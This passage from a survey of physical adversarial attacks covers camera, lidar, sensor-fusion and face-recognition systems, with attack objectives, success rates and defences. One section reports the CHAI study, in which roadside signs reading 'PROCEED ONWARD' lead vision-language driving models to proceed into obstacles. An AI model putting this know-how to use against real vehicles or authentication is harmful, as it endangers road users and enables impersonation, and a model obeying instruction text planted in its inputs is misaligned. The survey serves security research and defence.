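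The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the title. All three attacks optimise for a single view, so their failure from other views is unsurprising. Lu and colleagues also acknowledged that their attack on YOLO was inefficient because it changed parts of the output unrelated to the sign. Their own results included some evidence against the title's claim. Signs altered to fool a separate classifier had coarser patterns, and those made with a single gradient-sign step reduced YOLO's detection rate at 1.5 metres from 30% to 7%.

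They ended by asking whether anyone could make an example that works under most viewing conditions. EOT and RP2 soon answered that question for classifiers, but the claim about detectors still stood. In October 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* reported that signs with Eykholt and colleagues' stickers did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies each one. Eykholt's team had shared its data for the test.

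Two months later, three of the four researchers behind the "no need to worry" paper published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), which presents a method that did fool both detectors. They call this surprising because a detector has to find its own box around the sign and can't place it very accurately, and they had expected small shifts of the box to disrupt the pattern. The examples also worked as physical objects, but needed large perturbations.

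*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) found that the variations used in RP2 were not enough to fool detectors, and extended the method. One version made detectors miss a real stop sign, and another used inconspicuous stickers to make them detect stop signs that did not exist.

*ShapeShifter* (2018) adapted EOT to Faster R-CNN. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), the attack averaged over variations including brightness, perspective, rotation and sign size. The changes to the sign were visible, and the paper says a person would probably notice them but still recognise a stop sign.

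Lu and colleagues were therefore right about the attacks they tested, but wrong to expect that the problem might turn out to be a curiosity. Their argument about voting over frames holds for some attacks but not others. If 84.8% of frames give the wrong label, as in Eykholt and colleagues' drive-by test, a majority vote makes the outcome worse, but it would stop an attack that works in only two frames.

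### Cars, road surfaces, light and sound

Later researchers applied the same ideas to other parts of the scene. Vehicle camouflage, for example, covers a car with a pattern designed to make detectors miss or mislabel it. The attacker renders a 3D model of the car from many positions and uses the gradient to adjust the pattern. To hide the car from a detector, the attack can minimise E_T[max_b s_b(T(x))], where s_b is the score of box b and the maximum covers all boxes around the car.

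Athalye and colleagues attacked a classifier, not a detector, using ten simulated 3D objects that included a car and a taxi. The classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of views on average across the ten objects. They did not print either vehicle, so the result does not show how paint, reflections or dirt on a full-sized car would affect the attack.

Patterns on the road can mislead lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane. In 2021, Takami Sato and others attacked OpenPilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to many cars, with a patch designed to look like dirt on the road. Each steering error changes the camera's next view, so they optimised the patch over a sequence of frames, using a model of the car's motion to predict the later ones. In 80 scenarios based on recorded drives, the attack succeeded at least 97.5% of the time and took less than a second on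 average. They tested the effect on a real car by feeding a recorded attack into its software, not by driving it over a full-sized patch.

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes experiments in which road markings caused Autopilot on a production Tesla to follow a false lane into oncoming traffic.

The same survey describes Short-Lived Adversarial Perturbations (SLAP), which projects a pattern of light onto a sign. The attacker can switch the projector off and leave no trace. The optimisation has to account for how the projected colours combine with the sign's own. Because a projector can only add light, the pattern is fainter relative to the sign in sunlight. Adding 40 units of brightness to a surface that reflects 100 changes it by 40%, but if sunlight raises the surface to 1,000, the change is only 4%. The researchers reported success rates of up to 99% in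 dim conditions, but they tested research detectors and sign classifiers, not a production vehicle.

Sound can blur the images from a camera that uses a motion sensor for stabilisation. In 2021, Xiaoyu Ji and others used sound to make the sensor register movement while the camera was still. The camera then compensated for the false movement, which blurred the image. For example, if a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels corrects for a false rotation of 0.5 radians a second during a 20-millisecond exposure, the image smears by 10 pixels.

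The researchers chose blur that made detectors miss real objects, detect nonexistent ones or mislabel real ones. They tested four academic detectors and one from Apollo, Baidu's self-driving project. The road tests used a phone camera in a moving car, not a vehicle's built-in camera. The attack has no effect on a camera without this kind of stabilisation.

### Signs that give orders

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in words. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, attacked such systems with readable signs. A model that has to decide whether to stop may treat "PROCEED ONWARD" on a sign as an instruction, much like the roadside placard discussed under the definitions. Given n pictures of a scene, the attack chooses the sign's text and colours, together called π, to

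maximise Σᵢ 1[f(q, g(Iᵢ, π)) = tᵢ].

Here g adds the sign to picture Iᵢ, q is the system's written instructions, and f is the model's answer. The term is 1 if that answer is the attacker's target tᵢ and 0 otherwise. Another language model generates phrases, using the ones that fail as feedback. A random search then tests combinations of phrases and colours, concentrating on those that succeed most often. The attacker needs to know q and be able to query the model, but doesn't need its weights.

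One target was DriveLM, a research system that prompts a vision-language model with a series of questions about six camera images before choosing an action. Burbano and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o and the smaller open model InternVL2.5 8B. They digitally added the signs to photographs from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 81.8% of the images used to design it. The table gives the results for new images and for a small robotic car that should have stopped for another robot in its path.

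| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign at the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The columns without a sign provide a baseline, because these models sometimes choose the attacker's target even when no sign is present. On DriveLM, the sign raised InternVL's rate by only about 18 percentage points, and the rates with and without the sign each have an uncertainty of around 15 points. The effect on GPT-4o is much clearer.

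The wording contributed more to the attack's success than the colours. In a test where the attack always aimed to make the model choose to proceed, plain black and white signs with phrases from the search succeeded against GPT-4o on 66.2% of images. Optimising the colours as well raised this to 84.2%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in individual examples.

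In one answer about the robotic car, GPT-4o noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but then said that the sign suggested it was safe to proceed. Burbano and colleagues attribute the attacks' higher success rates against GPT-4o to its better ability to read text. If they are right, improving a model's reading will not protect it and may make it easier to command. Both models are now old, and newer ones may treat signs differently. The researchers did not test a production vehicle.

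### Stripes that change the apparent distance

Some vehicles and robots estimate distance with two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures its disparity, the difference in its horizontal position. The distance is

Z = fB/d,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and d the disparity. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.3 metres, a disparity of 15 pixels means a distance of 20 metres.

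A regular pattern makes the matching ambiguous because every stripe looks like its neighbours. If the stripes in this example repeat every 5 pixels, the software may match a stripe to the one next to it. The disparity then becomes 20 or 10 pixels, so the object appears 15 or 30 metres away. The error comes from the matching problem itself, so an attacker doesn't need the gradient of any particular network.

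The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack that makes perception systems misjudge distance. Researchers at the university and two Japanese universities projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. A small pattern in the right place could be enough, and ordinary objects such as striped fences can cause the same error without an attacker.

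The team used simulations and a real vehicle at the university's test site. The announcement gives no success rates and does not say that the vehicle was running a manufacturer's production system. The full study is due at a security conference in November 2026.

### Pulses of light against HDR cameras

Many cameras take several exposures in quick succession and merge them, so that both bright and dark areas stay visible. This is called temporal high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, and it assumes that the light stays about the same from one exposure to the next. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, break that assumption with pulses of light. The extra light that reaches exposure b is

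Q_b = E ∫ p(t) dt over the time of exposure b,

where E is the strength of the light at the camera and p(t) is 1 during a pulse and 0 between pulses. A short exposure may fall between two pulses and receive nothing, while a long one catches at least part of a pulse. The exposures then disagree about the scene, and merging them can make the picture darker, brighter or uneven. The damage occurs before any neural network receives the image.

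The effect varied between cameras. On a Wyze security camera, about a third of frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light of the same measured brightness. The camera also switched on its own night lighting in all 10 trials with pulses, but in none of the 20 trials with steady or irregularly flashing light. Several other cameras mainly produced brighter pictures. HDR merging may not fully explain the darkening, because 27% of frames from one camera without it also lost at least half their brightness.

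Domeke and colleagues ran the driving test in a parked vehicle with a comma 3X, an add-on device that runs OpenPilot. The light was 3 metres directly in front of the camera. In 23% of frames, the area around a traffic cone became at least 50% darker, and in the worst frame the cone's contrast with its background fell by 90.8%. The areas around a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, with glare nearby.

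OpenPilot's screen normally showed a green path when the way was clear and a red one when an object blocked it. Under the light pulses, it showed neither. The researchers did not look inside the software and do not claim that detection, planning or control failed. In this test, they compared the pulses only with the light off, so steady glare from the same position might have caused some of the effect.

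Distance and daylight limit the attack. In simulation, its effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daytime the attack changed the image's brightness by less than about 8% even at close range. Domeke and colleagues tested an add-on system that drivers can buy, but not a carmaker's built-in system or a moving car.

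## Attacks on lidar and on combined sensors

An attacker can make a lidar detector fail by placing an object with a misleading shape in the scene or by sending light into the sensor. The lidar measures the misleading object correctly, but the software misinterprets the resulting points. Light sent into the sensor makes the point cloud itself wrong.

### Objects with a misleading shape

To design such an object, the attacker has to calculate how a change in its shape would alter the detector's output. The object starts as a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. A simulated lidar then works out where each beam meets the mesh. If a beam in direction u (a vector of length 1) hits a triangle with corners v₁, v₂ and v₃, the lidar records the point

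p = tu, with t = (n·v₁) / (n·u) and n = (v₂ − v₁) × (v₃ − v₁).

Here t is the distance from the sensor and n is a vector at right angles to the triangle. The attacker adds these points to a recorded scan, deletes the points that the object would block, and runs the detector. To hide a car whose true box is b*, the attack can minimise

L = −Σ_b IoU(b, b*) log(1 − s_b),

where the sum covers all candidate boxes b, s_b is a box's confidence score, and IoU is intersection over union. A candidate that matches the car exactly adds 2.3 to L if its score is 0.9, but only 0.1 if its score is 0.1. The chain rule links this loss back through the points to the corners of the mesh, so the attacker can move the corners in the direction that lowers it.

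The attacker controls few points this way. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, they are about 7 cm and 14 cm apart at 20 metres. An object 70 cm wide and 50 cm high returns only about 35 points at that distance, and the lidar misses most details smaller than the gaps. The attacker also has to average over many distances and angles, as expectation over transformation does for printed patterns.

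In 2019, Yulong Cao and others used this approach to make objects that the lidar detector in Baidu's Apollo software failed to report. They 3D-printed some of the objects and tested them with a real lidar. In 2020, James Tu and others designed an object that sits on a car's roof and hides the whole car from a lidar detector. One shape worked on many different cars, with a success rate of about 80% in simulation. The detector misses the car even though most of the car's own lidar points remain in place.

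*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) presents the use of mirrors as a new class of lidar attack. Mirrors are cheaper than attacks that need a laser or a custom-made shape. A lidar calculates the position of each point as if light travelled out and back in a straight line. If a mirror 10 metres away deflects a beam onto a wall 5 metres from the mirror, the lidar records a point 15 metres away, in the direction of the mirror. If the deflected light never returns, the lidar records nothing.

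### Sending light to the sensor

A basic lidar can't distinguish an echo of its own laser pulse from a false pulse sent by an attacker. If a false pulse arrives 67 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar records a point 10 metres away in the direction it is scanning, wherever the attacker is.

The first attack of this kind, in 2015, sent the lidar's own pulses back to it. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) explains that this can't create an object closer to the lidar than the attacker is, because the pulse has to reach the attacker first. To create a closer object, the attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire, which is possible with older lidars because they fire in a fixed sequence. Researchers call an attack that uses this prediction synchronised.

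Early synchronised attacks could inject only about 10 points, while a car just ahead normally returns around 2,000. Attackers therefore had to find small patterns that a detector would mistake for a car. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) repeated an existing attack and found that injecting points without tailoring them to the detector was not enough to fool it. Optimising the pattern against Apollo's detector raised the success rate to around 75%.

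In 2020, Jiachen Sun and others developed an attack that did not need the detector's weights. A real car returns few points if it is far away or mostly hidden by another vehicle, so detectors learn to accept sparse patterns as cars. The detectors they tested did not check whether anything was hiding the rest of the car, so an attacker could copy a sparse pattern and place it close to the victim with nothing in front of it. The attack used up to 200 points and had an average success rate of around 80%.

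Sato and colleagues later injected more than 6,000 points, spread over more than 80 degrees of one older lidar's view. This is enough to draw the whole front of a nearby car, so the attacker no longer has to exploit a weakness in the detector. Within a single scan, the points missed their intended positions by about 10 cm, and the pattern shifted by about 35 cm between scans.

Removing an object also relies on false echoes. When a false echo is strong enough to replace the true one, the point moves from the object's surface to another position. Researchers have used this in several ways:

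- *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021) moves up to 200 points out of the object's bounding box, so that too few remain for the detector to recognise it. (Sato and colleagues describe this attack as adding points inside the box, but its aim is to move them out.)
- The physical removal attack in *You Can't See Me* (2022), which appeared at a security conference in 2023, moves points so close to the lidar that they fall below its minimum range. The lidar or driving software then discards them as unreliable. In tests with moving vehicles, the attack removed 90% of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7%.
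- The high-frequency removal attack from Sato and colleagues floods the lidar with pulses, which scatters the object's points to random distances. It removed more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 metres, enough to cover five cars.

Attackers can also optimise the pattern of false points, as *PLA-LiDAR* did in 2023. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, explains that this attack hides an object by suppressing the candidate boxes near it. It creates an object by raising the scores of boxes in an empty area or by replaying points recorded from a real object.

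Besides detection, lidar attacks can target how a vehicle works out its own position. Some vehicles do this by matching lidar scans to a map they build as they drive. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) disrupts this process with false points that change over time, even in surroundings with many distinctive features.

### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

The features that stop newer lidars from picking up a neighbouring lidar's light as their own also make spoofing harder. Timing randomisation adds an unpredictable delay before each pulse. If the delay varies by up to 100 nanoseconds, an attacker's fake points, all meant for one distance, are spread over 15 metres. Pulse fingerprinting gives the light a pattern, probably the interval between two consecutive pulses, and the lidar rejects echoes that don't match it.

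Sato and colleagues studied nine lidars and reported injection results for seven. They used synchronised pulses on the two older ones and rapid pulses with random timing on the rest.

| Lidar | Relevant feature | False points | Angle covered | Success rate within that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | none (older type) | 6,523 | 82.7° | 98.5% |
| VLP-32c | fires two lasers at once (older type) | 9,711 | 73.2° | 82.9% |
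| Horizon | random timing | 19,182 | 103.4° | 79.9% |
| Helios | random timing | 3,203 | 34.2° | 19.4% |
| L515 | random timing | 321 | 81.7° | 0.1% |
| OS1-32 | random timing | 28 | 0.72° | 43.8% |
| XT32 | fingerprinting | 113 | 70° | 2.1% |

The attacker could choose the pattern of false points on only one of the seven lidars, the VLP-16. Most earlier studies had tested only this lidar, and their carefully shaped patterns would not work on the other six. On the VLP-32c, the false points came in pairs at the same distance, because one false pulse affected two lasers. The Horizon recorded the most false points, but the attacker couldn't control where they appeared.

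Timing randomisation is therefore much better at stopping an attacker from injecting a chosen false object than at preventing disruption. High-frequency removal attacks don't need to predict the timing, because they send enough pulses to affect every measurement. The strength of the defence also varies between sensors. Kim and Kaur report that existing attacks can still succeed more than 35% of the time against industry-grade detectors when the lidar randomises its timing.

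Fingerprinting initially gave better protection, but a false pair of pulses can match the fingerprint by chance. If each random pair had a 2% chance of matching, the chance that at least one of 100 independent pairs would match during a measurement would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues used this weakness in an adaptive version of the high-frequency attack, described in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. The attack concentrates its pulses when the lidar is scanning the target, which allows a much higher pulse rate. On three commercial lidars, it removed over 96% of the points within an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high.

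The same study tested attacks from the roadside on a vehicle approaching at up to 60 km/h. Earlier physical tests had reached only 5 km/h and 15 metres, while the new system could aim at the lidar from 110 metres away. The original high-frequency attack had a success rate of at least 96% until the vehicle was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance at that speed. The adaptive version succeeded every time until the vehicle was 40 metres away. At 60 km/h, a vehicle takes about 5.4 seconds to travel from 110 metres to 20 metres, so the attacker has to keep the light on the sensor for many consecutive scans.

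These results are much stronger evidence of a practical threat than a laboratory bench test, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The road was straight and flat, and the attacker knew the lidar's height. When Sato and colleagues tested a removal attack on a vehicle running the self-driving software Autoware.ai, they limited its speed to 5 km/h and worked at night for safety. The vehicle's lidar, a VLP-32c, also has neither random timing nor fingerprinting.

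A more complex fingerprint would be harder to match by chance, but it needs more pulses. Sato and colleagues point out that more pulses either raise the laser power, which must stay eye-safe, or leave less power for measuring distant objects. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a sensor chip that randomly changes its parameters for every shot. In its threat model, the attacker may know how the defence works but cannot predict those parameters.

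Another approach tries to recover the scene after an attack. A jammed point cloud is almost random, so the points alone contain little information about the scene. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) instead uses the full waveform, a record of how the strength of the received light changes over time. This record may still contain the true echo even when the lidar would have reported a false one.

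### Do several sensors protect each other?

Researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor often suggest sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, as a defence. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a systematic review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, found that 16 included defences based on fusion, often without evidence that they would work. Only 7 of the 48 studies attacked systems that combine sensors.

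The case for fusion assumes that an attacker cannot fool all the sensors in a consistent way and that the fusion rule relies on the sensors that are still working correctly. If either assumption is false, an attack can succeed despite the extra sensors.

No simple voting rule forces an attacker to fool both sensors in every attack. If a car accepts an object only when both its camera and lidar detect it, an attacker has to fool both sensors to create a false object but only one to hide a real object. If detection by either sensor is enough, the attacker has to fool both to hide a real object but only one to create a false object. Real fusion systems weigh the evidence in more complex ways, but they still need a way to handle disagreement between the sensors.

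In 2021, Yulong Cao and others tested the first premise with a single object that fools a camera and a lidar together. The object's shape determines both its appearance in an image and the points it returns, so an attacker can optimise the shape against both at once:

minimise E_T[L_camera(T(M)) + λL_lidar(T(M))],

where M is the mesh, T varies the viewpoint, and λ balances the two losses. The researchers reported success rates above 90% across several types of object and fusion algorithms. They designed the objects with full access to the models, which an outsider may not have. The result still shows that different sensors don't necessarily fail independently, since one physical object can cause errors in both.

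An attacker may not even need to fool the camera. In 2022, Spencer Hallyburton and others introduced the frustum attack, which adds false lidar points that are consistent with what the camera sees. A camera gives an object's direction much more accurately than its distance. A point at sideways position X and distance Z appears in the image at

u = fX/Z,

where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a point 1 metre to the side and 20 metres away appears at u = 50, and so does a point 0.75 metres to the side and 15 metres away. All the positions that match a car's box in the image form a pyramid with its tip cut off, called a frustum. False points anywhere in this region agree with the camera's report of a car.

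ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, reports that a few false points in front of or behind a real car can shift its apparent position by several metres. All eight perception algorithms that Hallyburton and others tested were vulnerable, including those that fused camera and lidar data. Older spoofing attacks that placed a false car where the camera detected nothing did not defeat the fusion systems. Fusion therefore limits where an attacker can usefully place false points, but it doesn't remove the threat.

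Khan and colleagues tried to show that a coordinated attack on a camera and a lidar sensor could create a false pedestrian. They pasted a picture of a pedestrian into a camera image and added matching points to the lidar scan. The detector PointPillars detected the false pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the scene. Khan and colleagues describe PointPillars as a fusion model, but elsewhere they list it among detectors that use only lidar data. If they used the standard, lidar-only version, the picture could not have affected the result, and the test shows only that realistic false points can fool a lidar detector.

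### When the camera is the weak sensor

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) examines the second premise, that the system will rely on the healthy sensor. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and it works in darkness and fog but returns few points. The researchers tested five fusion algorithms on nuScenes data, changing either the camera images or the radar points but never both. The eight image changes were seven kinds of blur and a distortion that imitates an extra lens. The three radar changes were wrong distances, false points and missing points.

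The table shows some of their results as percentage changes from each algorithm's performance on unaltered data. The figures for the two object detectors, RADIANT and CRN, are changes in mean average precision, a measure of detection quality. The other three algorithms estimate distances across the scene, and their figures are changes in average error.

| Algorithm | Mild vertical blur | Strong vertical blur | 70% of radar points missing | Radar distances wrong by 200% |
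|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT (precision) | −20% | −25% | −3% | −4% |
| CRN (precision) | −14% | −25% | −3% | −8% |
| RC-PDA (error) | +48% | +175% | +4% | +21% |
| Cam&mmWave (error) | +251% | +412% | +3% | +13% |
| DORN (error) | +104% | +333% | +2% | +17% |

The radar data stayed correct when the images were blurred, but it did not prevent large errors. Zhou and colleagues explain that the algorithms rely mainly on the camera and use the radar as a supplement. The detectors commonly find possible objects in the image first and then keep only the radar points that match them. This filters out many false radar points, but the radar then can't easily make up for an object the camera missed.

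The radar changes therefore had a small effect partly because the algorithms depend little on radar. A system that relied on it more might cope better with a blurred camera and worse with false radar points. The comparison is also limited because there is no way to say how much blur is equivalent to losing 70% of the radar points. Zhou and colleagues did not optimise the changes against the models, so an optimised radar attack might do more damage. Nor did they test camera-only versions, which would have shown how much the radar helped.

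They suggest that future systems estimate each sensor's reliability continuously. One possible measure of disagreement between the distances from a camera and a radar is

e = |d_c − d_r| / (σ_c + σ_r + ε),

where σ_c and σ_r are the uncertainties of the two estimates and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the camera gives 20 metres with an uncertainty of 2 and the radar gives 30 metres with an uncertainty of 0.5, e is about 4. A high value shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault. Comparing both with a prediction from earlier frames might settle this, though Zhou and colleagues have not tested their proposals.

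### Checking for shadows and movement

A lidar's own data can also reveal some false objects. A real car blocks the beams that hit it, so it casts a "shadow" with few points behind it. Software can count the points inside a detected box (N_in) and the points that lie behind it along the same beams (N_behind), and calculate

r = N_behind / (N_in + N_behind).

If 1,000 lidar beams cross the box of a supposed car and only 60 return a point inside it, while the rest hit surfaces further away, then r, the share of beams that pass through the box, is 0.94. A solid car should give a value much closer to 0, because only a few beams pass through its windows. Sun and others based a defence called CARLO on this kind of check in 2020. CARLO reduced the average success rate of their own attack from around 80% to 5.5%.

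That result depends on the attacker having few points. Each false echo that replaces a true one also removes a point from the background, so a dense false car casts a shadow too. Sato and colleagues warn that defences that assume a spoofer cannot imitate a real object may fail against attacks as dense as theirs. However, such an attack requires control over the pattern of false points, which they achieved on only one older lidar. The frustum attack does not need to create a shadow, because it places its points near a real car that already casts one.

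A check on detected boxes also fails when an attack removes the object, since there is no box to check. The software could instead look for unexplained gaps in the point cloud, but dark or shiny surfaces can also cause gaps.

Other checks test whether an object moves plausibly from one scan to the next. In 2021, Zhongyuan Hau and others compared detected objects with predictions based on earlier motion, and reported detecting more than 98% of spoofing attacks. Kim and Kaur caution that the method may struggle with objects that are stationary or barely move. This gap is serious because a false parked car in the vehicle's lane could make the vehicle brake. The 35 cm shift between scans that Sato and colleagues measured might help expose such a car. At 10 scans a second, the false car would appear to jump at 3.5 metres a second, although a check this sensitive might also react to ordinary errors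 in a real car's bounding box.

An attacker who maintains the deception long enough may also corrupt the history that the check relies on. Hallyburton and others moved their false points consistently over several frames and misled the tracker as well as the detector. *ATLAS* (2026) provides a way to measure this effect on detectors that combine several scans. It simulates attacks on 195 recorded drives, which contain more than 460,000 point clouds, and separates the start of an attack, when the detector's memory is still clean, from later stages, when false data has built up.

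All these checks use the sensor's finished point cloud. In *Spoofing Detection for LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles*, Hu, Liu and colleagues argue that a spoofer can evade such checks by creating points that fit their surroundings as real ones would. They therefore propose looking for spoofing in the physical signal, before the sensor turns it into points.

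## Attacks on face authentication

Impersonation and dodging both depend on which side of the threshold the similarity score falls. Let e(x) be the embedding of image x, scaled to length 1, and let e_v and e_a be the stored embeddings of the victim and the attacker. If the system receives the image x′ and its threshold is τ, then

- impersonation requires e(x′)·e_v ≥ τ;
- dodging requires e(x′)·e_a < τ.

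The dot product of two such embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. With the threshold of 0.4 from the earlier example, the system accepts any embedding within 66 degrees of the record. A stranger who scores 0.05 is 87 degrees from the victim's record, so an impersonation attack must turn the stranger's embedding at least 21 degrees towards it. A genuine photograph that scores 0.65 is 49 degrees from the record, so a dodging attack must turn its embedding at least 17 degrees away. Dodging is usually easier because many more directions lead away from one record than towards another.

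### What a false match rate measures

A false match rate of one in a million means that randomly chosen strangers rarely reach the threshold by chance, but it doesn't measure how hard it is for an attacker to reach it deliberately.

If strangers' embeddings were spread evenly in every direction across 128 dimensions, about 1.3 in a million would score 0.4 or more against a given record, and someone trying random faces would need about 760,000 on average. An attacker who can compute the gradient of the score doesn't have to search at random. That attacker's success depends on how much of the image they can change and how strongly the network responds to those changes, and tests on strangers' faces don't measure either of these.

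### Patterns, false faces and false video

Reports of "fooled" face recognition often mix up three attacks that need different resources.

| | Adversarial pattern | Presentation attack | Injection attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker does | wears a pattern or projects it onto their own face | shows the camera a photo, screen or mask | feeds false images into the system behind the camera |
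| What the attacker needs | a model to optimise against, or many queries | a likeness of the victim | a likeness of the victim and control of the device or data path |
| What the liveness check receives | a living face with something added | an imitation of a face | images that may show a living face |

The categories can overlap. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 defines a presentation attack broadly enough to include patterned glasses, since the wearer presents them to the camera to interfere with the system. An attacker could also inject an image that contains an optimised pattern. Each category still needs its own evidence, because a successful deepfake doesn't show that patterned glasses work, or vice versa.

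### Patterned eyeglasses

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, limited their attack to printed eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the pixels in the face image. They had first altered whole faces digitally, which always worked and changed each pixel by an average of only 1.7 brightness steps. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 steps, which would hide such a small change.

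To impersonate a target t, the attack looks for the frame pattern r that

minimises Σ_{x∈X} L(F(x + r), t) + κ₁TV(r) + κ₂NPS(r),

where X is a set of photographs of the wearer and κ₁ and κ₂ are weights. The total variation, TV, keeps the pattern smooth:

TV(r) = Σ √((rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²).

A plain area adds nothing to this sum, while a checkerboard of 0s and 1s adds √2 for each pixel. Cameras record such abrupt changes poorly. The non-printability score, which RP2 also used for road signs, is the product of a colour p̂'s distances from all the printable colours in a set P:

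NPS(p̂) = Π_{p∈P} |p̂ − p|.

The attack adds up the scores of all the pixels in the frames.

This 2016 attack came before Athalye and colleagues published expectation over transformation in 2017, although Li and colleagues write in their survey that the attack used that method. The attack optimised one pattern over many photographs of the wearer and, at each step, randomly shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees. The principle is similar to expectation over transformation, but the range of variation was much narrower.

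Three of the researchers wore the frames to test two networks, one that picks a name from a fixed list of 10 people and one that picks from a list of 143. Dodging therefore meant being given any name but the wearer's, and impersonation meant being given the target's. The last column counts only photographs in which the target's probability also exceeded a security threshold.

| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation above threshold |
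|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | C | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At its threshold, the smaller network accepted none of the ordinary impostors in the test data and 92.3% of genuine images. It still accepted two of the three wearers in about half or more of their photographs, so a low false match rate is little evidence that a system can resist a deliberate attack.

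Wearer C could not dodge the smaller network in any photograph with the standard frames, and needed larger ones that covered 10% of the image. The researchers suspect the standard frames failed because he was the only person in that network's training set who wore glasses. All the photographs were taken in a room without outside windows, with the wearer at a fixed distance and keeping a neutral expression.

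Sharif and colleagues also attacked a commercial online service without access to its model. They added the frames digitally and didn't test printed ones. All four chosen impersonations succeeded, with averages ranging from 25 to 134 queries. The service returned its three most likely names with confidence scores, which is much more feedback than a locked phone gives.

The same team replaced the hand-written smoothness term with a generative adversarial network in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018). They trained the generator G to

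minimise Loss_G − κ Σ_z Loss_F(x + G(z)).

The first term falls when a second network classifies the generated frames as real, and Loss_F rises as the face network's output gets closer to the wrong answer the attacker wants. The team also modelled the effects of head position and lighting. Three researchers again wore the frames, this time to attack four networks based on two designs, VGG and OpenFace. The table shows results averaged over the three wearers.

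| Network | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 people | 98% | 96% | 57% |
| VGG, 143 people | 99% | 40% | 14% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | 94% | 64% | 58% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | 99% | 71% | 21% |

Across all four networks, dodging succeeded in 97% of video frames and impersonation in 68% (70% elsewhere in the paper). The 2016 method's success rates in the same test were 67% and 31%. But when an impersonation failed, the researchers usually tried another target and reported only the last one. They tried 22 targets to get 12 results. If the ten abandoned targets count as 0%, the average impersonation rate drops to 37%, which is a better estimate for an attacker who needs one particular person's account.

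All these results assume that the attacker has full access to the network. The researchers tested transfer only for dodging. Of the video frames in which dodging worked against a VGG network, 44% to 52% also worked against an OpenFace network trained to recognize the same number of people. From OpenFace to VGG, the figure was 20% to 28%. Part of the transfer to OpenFace occurs because that design handles glasses poorly. Even glasses without an adversarial pattern led to dodging 14% to 22% of the time.

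The new frames were also less conspicuous. In an online study, 301 participants judged 61% of real designs to be real, compared with 47% of the new adversarial designs and about a third of the older ones. They saw flat pictures of the frames with no one wearing them.

### Light, make-up and generated patches

An attacker can use projected light instead of a printed object. In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020) projected patterns onto the attacker's face. They argue that this suits attacks on many users, because the attacker can switch targets by changing the pattern instead of making a new object. The pattern has to land on the right part of the face, and its colours have to look as intended after reflecting off the skin.

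One study of visible projection attacks tested 50 people and reported success both with and without access to the model. According to *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, the targets were two open-source systems and one commercial one. Li and colleagues' survey lists a best success rate of 92%, but a single figure can't describe the results for both levels of access. A visible projection would be obvious to anyone nearby. *Invisible Mask* (2018) avoids this by using infrared light, which some cameras record and people can't see.

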